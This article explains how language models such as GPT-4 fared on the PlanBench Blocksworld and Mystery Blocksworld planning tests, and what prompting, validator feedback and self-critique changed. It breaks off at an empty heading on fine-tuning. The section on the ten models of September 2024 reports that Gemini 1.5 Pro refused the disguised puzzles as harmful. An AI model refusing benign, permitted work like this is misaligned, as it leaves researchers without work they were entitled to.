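# Language model planning failures that persisted despite extensive prompt engineering

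## What do these planning tests ask, and why is a failure hard to interpret?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. The field is decades older than the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and it has its own puzzles and competition. From 2022, researchers used those puzzles to test whether language models, which learn to continue text, had also learned to reason. Their main puzzle was Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to form the required stacks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, failed most of the Blocksworld problems, and nearly all of them when the researchers disguised the words. The failures persisted through a long series of changes to the prompts.

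Some people read these failures as evidence that language models match patterns and cannot plan. Others suspect that the testers had not yet found the right way to prompt the models. Judging between these views requires knowing what a planning problem is and what counts as solving it.

### The parts of a planning problem

A planning problem is built from facts, which are simple statements that are either true or false, such as "block C is on block A" or "the hand is empty." A state is the full list of facts that hold at one moment, and an action changes the state. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can happen, its add effects are the facts it makes true, and its delete effects are the facts it makes false. The possible facts and actions together form the domain. A particular problem adds a starting state and a goal, which is the set of facts that must hold at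 the end. A plan is an executable sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where every goal fact is true.

In symbols, an action *a* is executable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it produces the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A sequence of actions is a valid plan if each action can be carried out in the state left by the one before it, and the final state satisfies the goal.

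Planning is "classical" when the starting state is fully known and the effect of every action is certain. Everyday tasks seldom meet those conditions, and the field has richer formalisms for them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the best-known planning benchmark for language models, uses classical planning because it is the most basic kind.

Planners usually read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *Pddl*, set out its syntax for the planning competition of that year, hoping to encourage standard collections of problems in one notation. In PDDL the rule for picking a block up from the table looks roughly like this:

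```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (hand-empty)) (not (on-table ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
```

The question mark indicates a variable, so one rule covers every block.

### One Blocksworld problem

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks using four actions. It can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, and stack a held block on another. The hand can hold only one block at a time. A block is clear when nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

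Suppose that C is on A, while A and B stand on the table. B and C are clear and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions achieve it:

| Step | Action | Facts that must hold | Facts that become true | Facts that become false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C on A; C clear; hand empty | holding C; A clear | C on A; C clear; hand empty |
| 2 | Put down C | holding C | C on table; C clear; hand empty | holding C |
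| 3 | Pick up B | B on table; B clear; hand empty | holding B | B on table; B clear; hand empty |
| 4 | Stack B on C | holding B; C clear | B on C; B clear; hand empty | holding B; C clear |
| 5 | Pick up A | A on table; A clear; hand empty | holding A | A on table; A clear; hand empty |
| 6 | Stack A on B | holding A; B clear | A on B; A clear; hand empty | holding A; B clear |

A reader can check the plan by confirming that each fact in the third column was true at the start or appeared in an earlier row, and that nothing has removed it since. For instance, step 5 needs A to be clear. C sat on A at the start, but step 1 cleared it and nothing has covered it again. All six steps pass, and both goal facts hold after the last one.

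No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The order also matters. The quickest way to get A on B is to set C aside and put A on B, but then B cannot move onto C because A is on top of it. Putting B on C straight away buries A under both. Planning researchers call this arrangement the Sussman anomaly, after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman, and use it to show that a planner cannot pursue its goals one at a time while ignoring how they interfere.

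### The same problem in disguise

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the words changed. Its deceptive form uses ordinary English words with misleading meanings. Valmeekam and colleagues print the full vocabulary in their appendix. Among the actions, pick up becomes "attack", put down becomes "succumb", stack becomes "overcome" and unstack becomes "feast". Among the facts, a clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a held block has "pain", and a block on another "craves" it.

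The starting state of the problem above now reads: object c craves object a; harmony; planet object a; planet object b; province object b; province object c. The goal is that object a craves object b and object b craves object c. The plan becomes:

| Step | Action | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feast object c from object a | c craves a; province c; harmony |
| 2 | Succumb object c | pain c |
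| 3 | Attack object b | planet b; province b; harmony |
| 4 | Overcome object b from object c | pain b; province c |
| 5 | Attack object a | planet a; province a; harmony |
| 6 | Overcome object a from object b | pain a; province b |

Each row corresponds to a row of the earlier table, with words replaced one for one. A program that finds plans by searching through states would pass through the same states in both versions. A randomized form uses strings of letters and digits as the replacements, so unstacking a block becomes "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr".

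Disguised planning problems are older than language models. Drew McDermott, who organised the 1998 planning competition, included them to check whether the competing planners were truly domain-independent, according to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). A domain-independent planner works from whatever rules it receives, with no special tricks for familiar puzzles. McDermott disguised a different puzzle. His two mystery domains were problems about transporting packages, under names that carried no useful meaning, according to *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests. Many of the plans that the 1998 entrants found ran to 30 or 40 steps and a few to more than 100, according to ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, so a six-step tower is a very small problem by the standards of the field.

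Disguising the names has a second purpose when the test is given to a language model. The phrase "pick up the red block" draws on everyday knowledge about blocks and hands that appears many times in the model's training text. Valmeekam and colleagues wanted to know whether a correct plan came from the rules in the prompt or from these associations. If it came from the rules, changing the names should make no difference. Critics have objected that this is unfair to a system trained entirely on ordinary language.

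### How PlanBench works

PlanBench turns such puzzles into a standard test. Two of its eight tasks test planning itself, by having the model produce a valid plan or an optimal one. The other six test related skills. In three of these, the model must judge whether a given plan works and identify its first fault, predict the state that a sequence of actions leads to, or recognise a familiar goal that has been reordered or trimmed. In the other three, it must reuse part of an earlier plan, replan after an unexpected event (the block in the hand is suddenly on top of another block), or apply a pattern from an example plan to a new problem. Most of the published argument concerns the first task, generating a valid plan.

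The main Blocksworld set has 600 fixed problems. In the companion study by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, these problems have three to five blocks each. Another set involves moving packages by truck and aeroplane. Including the disguised versions and all the tasks, the benchmark has about 26,250 prompts.

Each test follows the same steps. A generator produces a random problem in PDDL. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solves it to provide a reference plan and worked examples. A translator turns the problem into English by filling in sentence templates. The model replies, and an extraction program converts the reply back into formal actions. Finally, a plan validator called VAL goes through those actions as in the tables above, checking each action's preconditions, updating the state, and then checking whether the final state meets the goal.

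The prompt always begins with the rules of the domain. In the companion study, the researchers wrote the problem in either English or PDDL, and included either no solved example (a zero-shot prompt) or one (a one-shot prompt). In addition to these four formats, they tested a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The solved example in this format listed the state before each action, the reason the action was allowed and the state after it, and the model had to answer in the same style.

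VAL accepts any plan that works, whether or not it matches the reference. In one published example, the goal was to get an orange block onto a red one. The reference plan took four actions. GPT-4 took six because it first moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but its answer still counted as correct. A single invalid action makes a plan fail, however sensible the rest may look. In a one-shot Mystery problem, GPT-4 set one object aside properly and then wrote "attack object d", although object d craved object c at the time and so lacked the required "planet". In Blocksworld terms, GPT-4 tried to pick up from the table a block that was sitting on another block.

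This strictness was a large part of the appeal, since VAL makes no allowances for flawed plans and gives no hints. Earlier work had often asked models to plan weddings, menus or household chores. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that people tend to give such plans the benefit of the doubt because nobody has to execute them. A human who keeps pointing out flaws until the plan is right may also end up doing the planning. The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues.

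Planning was also attractive because new problems are easy to produce. In the benchmark's first version, Valmeekam (2022) had complained that existing reasoning tests were too simple to support the claims people were making for language models. When a test uses published questions, the answers may also be in the training data. A generator can always produce new planning problems, and a conventional planner can solve them with very little computation. The smallest problems offer little variety, since three labelled blocks can stand on a table in only 13 ways and five blocks in 501, but one can always add blocks or change the names.

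### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A PlanBench score measures precisely what the model wrote, but is much less informative about what it could have written. When an answer is marked wrong, the model may be unable to plan, may have misread a clumsy sentence, or may have found a good plan but written it in a form the extraction program could not read. The companion study ran each set of problems once per prompt format, with the model's randomness turned off, so each score is based on a single answer per problem.

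Researchers use "elicitation" to mean any effort to get a model to show an ability it may have, by prompting, sampling, feedback, tools or light training. One convincing demonstration is enough to establish that a model can plan, because the claim is only that some way of asking brings out correct plans. Establishing that a model cannot plan would mean ruling out every way of asking, including those nobody has thought of yet, so even a hundred failures don't settle the question. This difference is the elicitation asymmetry. However, a correct answer can also come from memory or luck, and the disguised vocabulary is used partly to rule out such false successes.

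A small example comes from the comments on eggsyntax's LessWrong post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024), which asked whether language models can reason generally and counted Blocksworld among the evidence against. A commenter brought up a puzzle that Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the group behind PlanBench, had given to the *New York Times* as a case where current models fail. Block C is on block A, and B is on the table; how can one build A on B on C without moving C? This is impossible because A is stuck under C. The commenter found the original wording needlessly hard to parse, put the starting position and the two goals on separate lines, and reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then had no trouble, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed less reliable.

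Another participant then gave Claude 3 Opus the original sentence, and it got that right too. So the clumsy wording cannot be the whole explanation for the failure, and the choice of model may have mattered more. The reported failure was real, but it was very weak evidence of how other models, or the same model on another day, would answer the same question.

A failure may also be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Kambhampati had posted a wrong answer to the problem worked above, in which C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal is to stack A on B on C. A LessWrong user gave the same problem to a different model 96 times. It answered correctly 76 times and incorrectly 6 times. The other 14 answers were correct only if several blocks can be moved at once, which the question had not ruled out.

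A failure on PlanBench is much easier to interpret than a failure on a newspaper puzzle, because the prompts state every rule, including the one about moving a single block at a time, and the luck of a particular puzzle averages out over 600 problems. But all 600 share the same template. If something in the template causes a model to make mistakes, testing more problems of the same form will only measure that effect more precisely.

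### Four claims of rising strength

Reports of failure in this literature slide easily from one claim to a stronger one. At least four are in play:

1. This prompt failed on this model.
2. No prompt would work on this model.
3. No standard language model can plan, where "standard" means a model such as GPT-4, without training to reason at length before it answers.
4. No system built on a language model can plan.

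Each claim implies the ones above it, so a counterexample to one also refutes every claim below it. If someone found a prompt that made GPT-4 plan reliably, only the claim that an earlier prompt had failed would still hold. Getting good plans by coupling GPT-4 to a validator would refute the claim about systems but not the claims about models. "Can plan" also needs a threshold, since it depends on how much reliability one requires whether a model that solves a puzzle 76 times out of 96 can solve it.

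PlanBench scores directly support the modest claim. In the companion study, Valmeekam and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that "LLMs can't plan even in a simple common sense domain", meaning when the models work alone. They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT family, a fine-tuned version of one of them, and, in preliminary runs, the open model BLOOM. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received all four basic prompt formats. That is a respectable sample for 2023, but generalizing from these models and prompts to language models in general needs further argument.

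Kambhampati argued in Communications of the ACM that nothing in how language models are trained and used suggests they can do "any type of principled reasoning", which often requires computationally hard search. His claim covers language models in general and is based on how they work, with the failed prompts as confirmation. If the argument is sound, it also applies to prompts nobody has tried, whereas a list of failures alone can't show that untried prompts would fail.

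The same researchers rejected the claim about systems. Their companion study found that GPT-4 produced many more correct plans in ordinary Blocksworld when it could try again after VAL reported its errors. They held that a language model can supply useful ideas to a larger system as long as another part of the system guarantees correctness.

In response to the sweeping claims, eggsyntax pointed to a pattern in which critics say language models can never do some task, and then the next version does it. That is a fair reason to distrust "never" as a claim about all language models, but a later model's success doesn't show whether GPT-4 itself had an ability to plan that no prompt had yet brought out. The only direct way to find out is to try something new with GPT-4.

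## How badly did language models fail at first?

The earliest models tested solved very few Blocksworld problems. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, solved 6 of 600 when given one worked example, and BLOOM solved 4 of the 250 it attempted. Instruct-GPT3, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, solved 41 of 600. Valmeekam and colleagues reported in early 2023 that neither GPT-3 model had solved any problem with five blocks. In one of the side tasks, the correct answer was the first part of the plan in the worked example, and GPT-3 got none of 600 right.

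GPT-4 did far better, according to the companion study's counts. The first three models received a one-shot prompt in English, and GPT-4 also received a zero-shot prompt.

| Problem set | GPT-3 | Instruct-GPT3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, one-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (600) | 6 | 41 | 37 | 206 | 210 |
| Logistics (200) | not tested | 3 | 1 | 28 | 15 |
| Mystery, deceptive (600) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26 | 1 |
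| Mystery, randomized (600) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The Logistics problems involve moving packages by truck and aeroplane. The counts are more reliable than the published percentages, a few of which are slightly off (210 of 600 is listed as 34.6%, but it is exactly 35%). Valmeekam and colleagues also report an average success rate of about 12% for GPT-4, but that average combines ordinary puzzles with disguised ones and doesn't represent either very well.

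GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and almost none of the disguised ones. It also did worse when the researchers stated the problems in PDDL, which gives the same rules without the ambiguity of English. It solved 75 of these with an example and 106 without one. GPT-3.5 failed the disguised problems differently, usually by replying that they had no solution.

### People on the same puzzle

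To check that Blocksworld is easy, the researchers gave 50 people one problem each. Thirty-nine produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible, although the researchers hadn't asked for the shortest plan. In a later experiment, 39 of 49 other people succeeded without help. A sample of 50 is small, but even a pessimistic estimate of the human success rate is above 60%, far higher than GPT-4's.

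The participants and GPT-4 did not work under quite equal conditions. The researchers recruited and paid the participants online, gave them a practice problem first, and offered a bonus for a valid plan. The instructions recommended pen and paper. Participants wrote a free-form plan and then converted it to formal actions chosen from a list. The researchers also read the free-form version to catch conversion mistakes. GPT-4's zero-shot prompt ended with "Just give the actions in the plan", which did not let it work through the problem in writing first. That restriction can't be the whole explanation, though, because a chain-of-thought prompt that had GPT-4 write out every state raised its score only to 214.

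A more serious limitation is that the participants only saw ordinary Blocksworld. The comparison of 78% with 34% therefore doesn't show how well people would handle the disguised version, with actions such as "feast object c from object a".

### How wrong were the plans?

A single illegal action fails a plan, so many failed plans could have been nearly correct. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore rescored GPT-4's plans more leniently, using two simplifications called relaxations. One ignores preconditions, so any action can happen at any time. The other ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once it becomes true.

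Applying both makes the test very easy. If C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B on C, the two-line plan "stack A on B, stack B on C" now passes, even though the hand never picks anything up and A is stuck under C. For a goal about which block sits on which, a plan passes if it includes each necessary stacking action, in any order. Yet about 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans still missed the goal. Unless the extraction program misread them, those plans left out an action that the goal required, so reordering their moves would not have fixed them.

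Another way to measure partly correct plans is to test how much they help LPG, a conventional planner that can repair a draft plan. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 15.8 search steps when it started from an empty plan, 20.1 from a random plan and only 8.9 from GPT-4's plan. Some of that saving must come from the third of GPT-4's plans that needed no repair. In the deceptive version of Mystery Blocksworld, LPG needed 16.1 steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from an empty plan. The disguise therefore removed nearly all of the plans' value to the planner.

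Results on the other PlanBench tasks suggest that part of the trouble was keeping track of the blocks. Predicting the state that a list of actions leads to requires tracking each change, but no search or foresight. Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 191 of 600 predictions right, slightly fewer than the number of plans it got right. It did better at judging given plans, with 352 of 600 correct. A model that loses track of the state so often will write invalid plans even if it has a sensible strategy, so a low planning score alone isn't enough to tell whether the model lacks a strategy or can't track the state.

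### Ten models in September 2024

The group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) gives counts for ten standard language models. The disguised problems in these counts are the deceptive kind.

| Model | Blocksworld, zero-shot | Blocksworld, one-shot | Mystery, zero-shot | Mystery, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
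| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 | refused | refused |
| GPT-4o mini | 53 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 | 0 of 500 | 2 of 500 |

The best score on ordinary Blocksworld had risen from 210 to 376, or just under 63%, with Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. The best Mystery score had not moved at all. It was still the 26 that GPT-4 had managed in 2023, and no model reached 5% with either prompt. Strictly, that covers nine models, because Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer the disguised problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful. (With all its talk of attacking, pain and succumbing, the prompt does read oddly.)

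Models that solved more ordinary problems did not always solve more disguised ones. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 ordinary problems and at most 8 disguised ones, while LLaMA 3 70B solved 205 ordinary problems and 15 disguised ones. If the models had been getting steadily better at working from stated rules, the two scores would probably have risen together.

Eight of the ten models in the table did worse on ordinary Blocksworld when the prompt included a worked example, although researchers generally expect one to help. LLaMA 3 70B's score fell from 205 to 76, while Gemini 1 Pro's rose from 3 to 68. The puzzles and models were the same, so the choice between two ordinary prompts could change a score severalfold.

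These are historical results for standard models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 587 ordinary and 317 disguised problems that same month. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested GPT-5 and other frontier models on competition problems, with a conventional planner for reference.

### From the collapse to "approximate retrieval"

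Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that a model that solves a third of the puzzles in one vocabulary and almost none in another was never planning. He calls what it does "approximate retrieval". A language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model can therefore mix pieces of many sources and can't be relied on to reproduce any of them faithfully. On this view, a correct Blocksworld plan is a good reconstruction of the sort of text that usually follows such a question.

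Kambhampati compares the problem of telling the two apart to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it may have had to reason. Once it was famous, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had practised on lists of interview questions. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and he wanted to know whether it had learned to plan or had just practised on a larger list. The argument from renaming runs as follows:

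1. Renaming the actions and facts leaves the problem and its solutions unchanged.
2. A system that works from the stated rules is therefore unaffected. Fast Downward, the conventional planner, solved all 600 problems in the ordinary, deceptive and randomized versions, taking about a quarter of a second each.
3. GPT-4 is affected drastically. Without an example it went from 210 correct plans to 1 in the deceptive version and 0 in the randomized one.
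4. So GPT-4's successes in ordinary Blocksworld did not come from working through the stated rules. They depended on the familiar words.
5. The best explanation of that dependence is approximate retrieval.

The facts in the first three steps are solid. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found that disguising Logistics also made no difference to Fast Downward's performance. The fourth step also assumes that genuine reasoning would survive a change of names, which critics dispute. Even without that assumption, the drop shows that GPT-4's ordinary score did not measure how well it could apply unfamiliar rules.

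One of GPT-4's published answers looks very much like pattern copying. In a randomized problem, translated back into blocks, A sits on B, D sits on C, and the goal is to have C on A. The correct plan uses the same four actions, in the same order, as the worked example in the prompt: unstack D from C, put D down, pick up C and stack it on A. GPT-4 reproduced the sequence but filled in the wrong blocks. It unstacked A from B, put A down, tried to pick up D and then stacked D back on C, without ever putting C on A.

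Other evidence for retrieval is weaker than it first appears. Valmeekam and colleagues took the problems that Instruct-GPT3 had solved, replaced the worked example in the prompt with a different one, and saw accuracy drop sharply. They concluded that the model was matching patterns in the prompt. But because they had selected only problems the model had solved, accuracy could only stay the same or fall, and some of the original successes may have been lucky. They also found that problems with short solutions were not reliably easier for GPT-4 than problems with long ones, and said they would expect this of a system that merely predicts the next word. The earlier GPT-3 models fit that description less well, since all their correct plans had eight actions or fewer.

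The last step in the argument, from dependence on words to retrieval, is the weakest. The test problems came from a random generator, so the models can't have been recalling stored answers to all of them. Kambhampati's term, approximate retrieval, allows for this because it includes recombining fragments into something new. But the more recombining it includes, the less it differs from limited, unreliable planning. A model that puts together valid plans for 376 of 600 random problems is doing something useful with the details of each problem. Kambhampati replies that a shortcut is not reasoning unless the system can also establish that its guess is correct. That standard is demanding, and it makes the disagreement partly about what "reasoning" should mean.

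### How strong a claim the counts support

The researchers vary in how strongly they state their conclusions. The companion study describes GPT-4's successes as "likely connected to pattern matching rather than reasoning". *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) says in one passage that language models are "more likely doing approximate retrieval of plans than actual planning", but elsewhere argues that they cannot plan by themselves at all. The cautious claim is a reasonable reading of the renaming results, but the stronger one applies to every standard model and every prompt, far more than the baseline tests covered.

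In these tests, with the rules stated and at most one example, none of the ten models planned reliably even in ordinary Blocksworld, and the nine that attempted the disguised version failed nearly every problem in it. The models came from four companies, so the result is unlikely to be specific to OpenAI's training.

It is hard to conclude from the baseline results that no prompt would have worked. Most of the ten models were tested with only two prompts each. LLaMA 3 70B had a 13% success rate with a one-shot prompt, but 34% when the example was removed. Since such a small change made that much difference, the baselines are not enough to predict what a determined search for a better prompt would achieve.

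## What did researchers try, and what still failed?

Between 2022 and 2024, Kambhampati's group rewrote the problems in another notation, had models write out their reasoning, explained the disguise used in Mystery Blocksworld, reported errors back, let GPT-4 check its own plans, and trained GPT-3 on solved puzzles. Some of these methods worked well in ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved nearly 90% of problems when a validator pointed out its mistakes. Almost nothing worked in Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's best scores were about 10% when it worked alone and 14% when it had 25 attempts per problem and VAL checked whether any was correct.

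### Format and examples

The simplest thing to change in a prompt is the notation. In the baseline tests, GPT-4 solved two to three times as many ordinary Blocksworld problems in English as in PDDL. English was a large advantage only in ordinary Blocksworld, where the sentences describe a familiar scene. In Valmeekam and colleagues' companion study, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 Logistics problems in each notation when given one example. In deceptive Mystery Blocksworld, it solved 26 of 600 in English and 17 in PDDL with an example, and 1 in English and 3 in PDDL without one. These results don't fit the explanation that GPT-4 simply reads English better.

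A worked example also had uneven effects. It did not help GPT-4 in ordinary Blocksworld but did help with the Logistics and Mystery problems in English. An example may matter more when the vocabulary is strange, because it shows what a plan looks like. The model can also copy the example, which will sometimes produce a correct plan by luck.

### Getting the model to write out its steps

State-tracking, the form of chain-of-thought prompting in which GPT-4 wrote out the state before and after each action, barely changed its score in ordinary Blocksworld. In the deceptive version, its score rose from 26 to 54 of 600 problems. Valmeekam and colleagues say this was not a significant improvement. A rise that large across 600 problems is very unlikely to be luck, but 9% is still a poor score.

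In one published answer, state-tracking failed on the small Mystery puzzle. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 had tried to pick up object d from the table while d sat on object c. With state-tracking, it copied out the starting facts correctly, then made the same mistake. It justified the move by claiming that "planet object d" was true, although that fact was not in the list it had just written. It ended by stating that the goal was satisfied and the plan was valid, as the worked example did.

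In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested how specific instructions have to be before they help. They used especially simple Blocksworld problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal gives. The 261 problems had between 3 and 20 blocks, which is why GPT-4 did worse on them than on PlanBench's more complicated problems, which had at most five blocks. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, so the tallest needed 38.

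| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Solved examples from Blocksworld in general | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Examples with state-tracking | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Solved examples of building one tower | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| An explained method for all Blocksworld problems | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
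| An explained method for building one tower | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

The general method is to put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. It solves any Blocksworld problem, with plans at most twice as long as the shortest possible. GPT-4 scored 51.3% when prompted with this method, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrowest prompt. These results are stronger than Stechly and colleagues suggest when they write that only the narrowest prompt came anywhere near GPT-4's top score of 59.3%.

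In the table, GPT-4 improved greatly only when the prompt explained how to decide which block to move next, which suggests that this strategy, supplied by a person, made the difference. With solved examples of exactly the right kind but no explanation, GPT-4 reached only 8.8%. With state-tracking examples, which explain why each action is legal but not how to choose it, it reached 6.9%.

Two other findings support a more pessimistic reading. When Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the whole class of problems it was written for, only the narrowest prompts brought a meaningful gain, so the general method helped little across Blocksworld problems. The gains also faded as the towers grew taller than the two or three blocks in the examples. The method is the same for 20 blocks as for three, so a model that had learned it should have been able to solve the taller towers too.

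A longer plan gives more chances for a slip, and small errors might add up. The researchers tested this with arithmetic, where they could check every possible step. GPT-4 Turbo got all 118 of the single-digit calculations right when given them one at a time, but its accuracy still fell as the expressions grew longer. This makes a simple build-up of errors a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a calculation may be easier on its own than in the middle of a long answer.

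They also tried self-consistency, which means taking several answers to the same question and keeping the most common one. With five answers per problem and the narrow prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. The method suits questions with a single short answer, but a planning problem can have many valid plans and vastly more invalid ones. For most problems, the five answers were all different, so the researchers had to pick one at random.

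### Explaining the disguise

If the strange words were the obstacle, explaining them should remove most of the difficulty. In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt with the ordinary meaning of every disguised fact and action in Mystery Blocksworld. The prompt also suggested thinking of the objects as alphabet blocks and asked for the final plan in the disguised words.

GPT-4 could solve about 35% of ordinary Blocksworld problems. The researchers reasoned that language models are also good at translating, so if GPT-4 could combine the two skills, the key should raise its Mystery score most of the way to 35%. With the key it reached 10%, well above the 1 problem in 600 it solved with neither a key nor an example, but barely above the 9% it reached with state-tracking and no key.

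This is one of the most informative failures because GPT-4 no longer had to guess what anything meant. But the test doesn't show what went wrong, because GPT-4 had to translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back in a single reply, and a mistake at any stage would spoil the result. Three separate requests would have shown which stage was failing. The researchers also don't say how many problems they used.

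### Feedback from a validator

In backprompting, a program describes a plan's errors to the model and asks for another plan. The companion study used 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed in each of three domains, and allowed up to 15 rounds per problem. After each invalid plan, the plan validator VAL reported the first illegal action and its unmet precondition, for instance that the red block had to be clear. If all the actions were legal, it listed the goals that the plan had missed.

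With feedback from the plan validator VAL, GPT-4 found a valid plan for 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of the 50 Logistics problems, after an average of three to four rounds. In deceptive Mystery Blocksworld, it solved only 5 of 50. If the 50 Blocksworld problems were typical of GPT-4's failures, adding VAL would raise its overall Blocksworld score from 34% to about 88%. GPT-4 with VAL scored 88% in a later experiment on 100 problems.

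The feedback gives a model both information about its mistakes and another chance to guess. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the two using 100 problems per domain. GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems in one attempt. It solved 68% when given 15 fresh attempts without feedback, with VAL accepting any valid plan. Extra guesses therefore account for much of the improvement.

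In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, more detailed feedback seems to have helped GPT-4, although they report that the level of detail made very little difference. GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when VAL's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback identified the first error. In Mystery Blocksworld, the extra detail didn't help. GPT-4 solved 10 of 100 problems when the feedback was only that its plans were wrong, and 8 when it identified the first error. Without any feedback, GPT-4 solved 9 with 15 attempts and 14 with 25.

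Those 14 successes are weak evidence of a hidden ability, because some of the puzzles are small enough to solve by chance. In the puzzle above where d sits on c, a sits on b and the goal is to have c on a. A program choosing at random among the legal actions would find the four-action solution about once in 54 attempts, so it would have a 37% chance of finding it at least once in 25. GPT-4 also had to work out which actions were legal, and random choice would rarely solve longer problems. Still, a model can solve a few of these problems in 25 attempts without planning.

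In the published backprompting transcript for this puzzle, GPT-4's sixth plan ended with exactly the four actions that solve the problem, but four needless actions before them left b on top of a. VAL reported that a lacked "province", meaning that it was not clear. GPT-4 only had to drop the first half of its plan, but it responded that the goal was impossible and repeated this almost word for word until the rounds ran out.

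In the same transcript, the researchers' prompt misstates the rule for "overcome" (stack). The prompt's version makes "pain" both true and false and omits that the stacked object becomes clear. The rule is correct elsewhere in the appendix. The mistake can't explain this failure, because the correct plan uses "overcome" only once, as the last step. But if all 50 prompts contained the same text, GPT-4 had a faulty rule whenever it had to build on a block it had just stacked.

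### Self-critique

VAL only works when someone has written down the rules formally, so it would be useful if a model could find its own mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used GPT-4 both to propose plans and to judge them. On 100 Blocksworld problems, with up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 55%, compared with 40% in a single attempt and 88% with feedback from VAL. The researchers present this as a poor result, and it is poor compared with the result using VAL. It is still better than a single attempt, although they point out that the extra guesses may explain the improvement.

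GPT-4 approved many invalid plans when it acted as the judge. Among the final plans, it had accepted 54 of the 55 valid ones and 38 of the 45 invalid ones. The second figure overstates how often it missed a bad plan. The process stopped once GPT-4 approved a plan and sent rejected plans back for another try, so most of the invalid plans it caught were replaced and never counted. When Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 a separate set of 500 Blocksworld plans to judge, it wrongly accepted 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 19%.

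In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 made the opposite error. It rejected 100 of 103 valid plans, and its score fell from 4% to zero with self-critique. It judged 398 of 500 plans correctly, one more than if it had rejected them all.

The early experiments did not use the best prompts for self-critique. The 2023 prompt for judging plans included no example of a checked plan and let GPT-4 respond in any form, and the researchers listed chain-of-thought prompting as something still to try. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind had models check the preconditions of each action in turn, which raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. They used different models, so their result doesn't show what GPT-4 would have done, but it does mean the earlier prompt was probably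 part of the problem.

### Fine-tuning GPT-3

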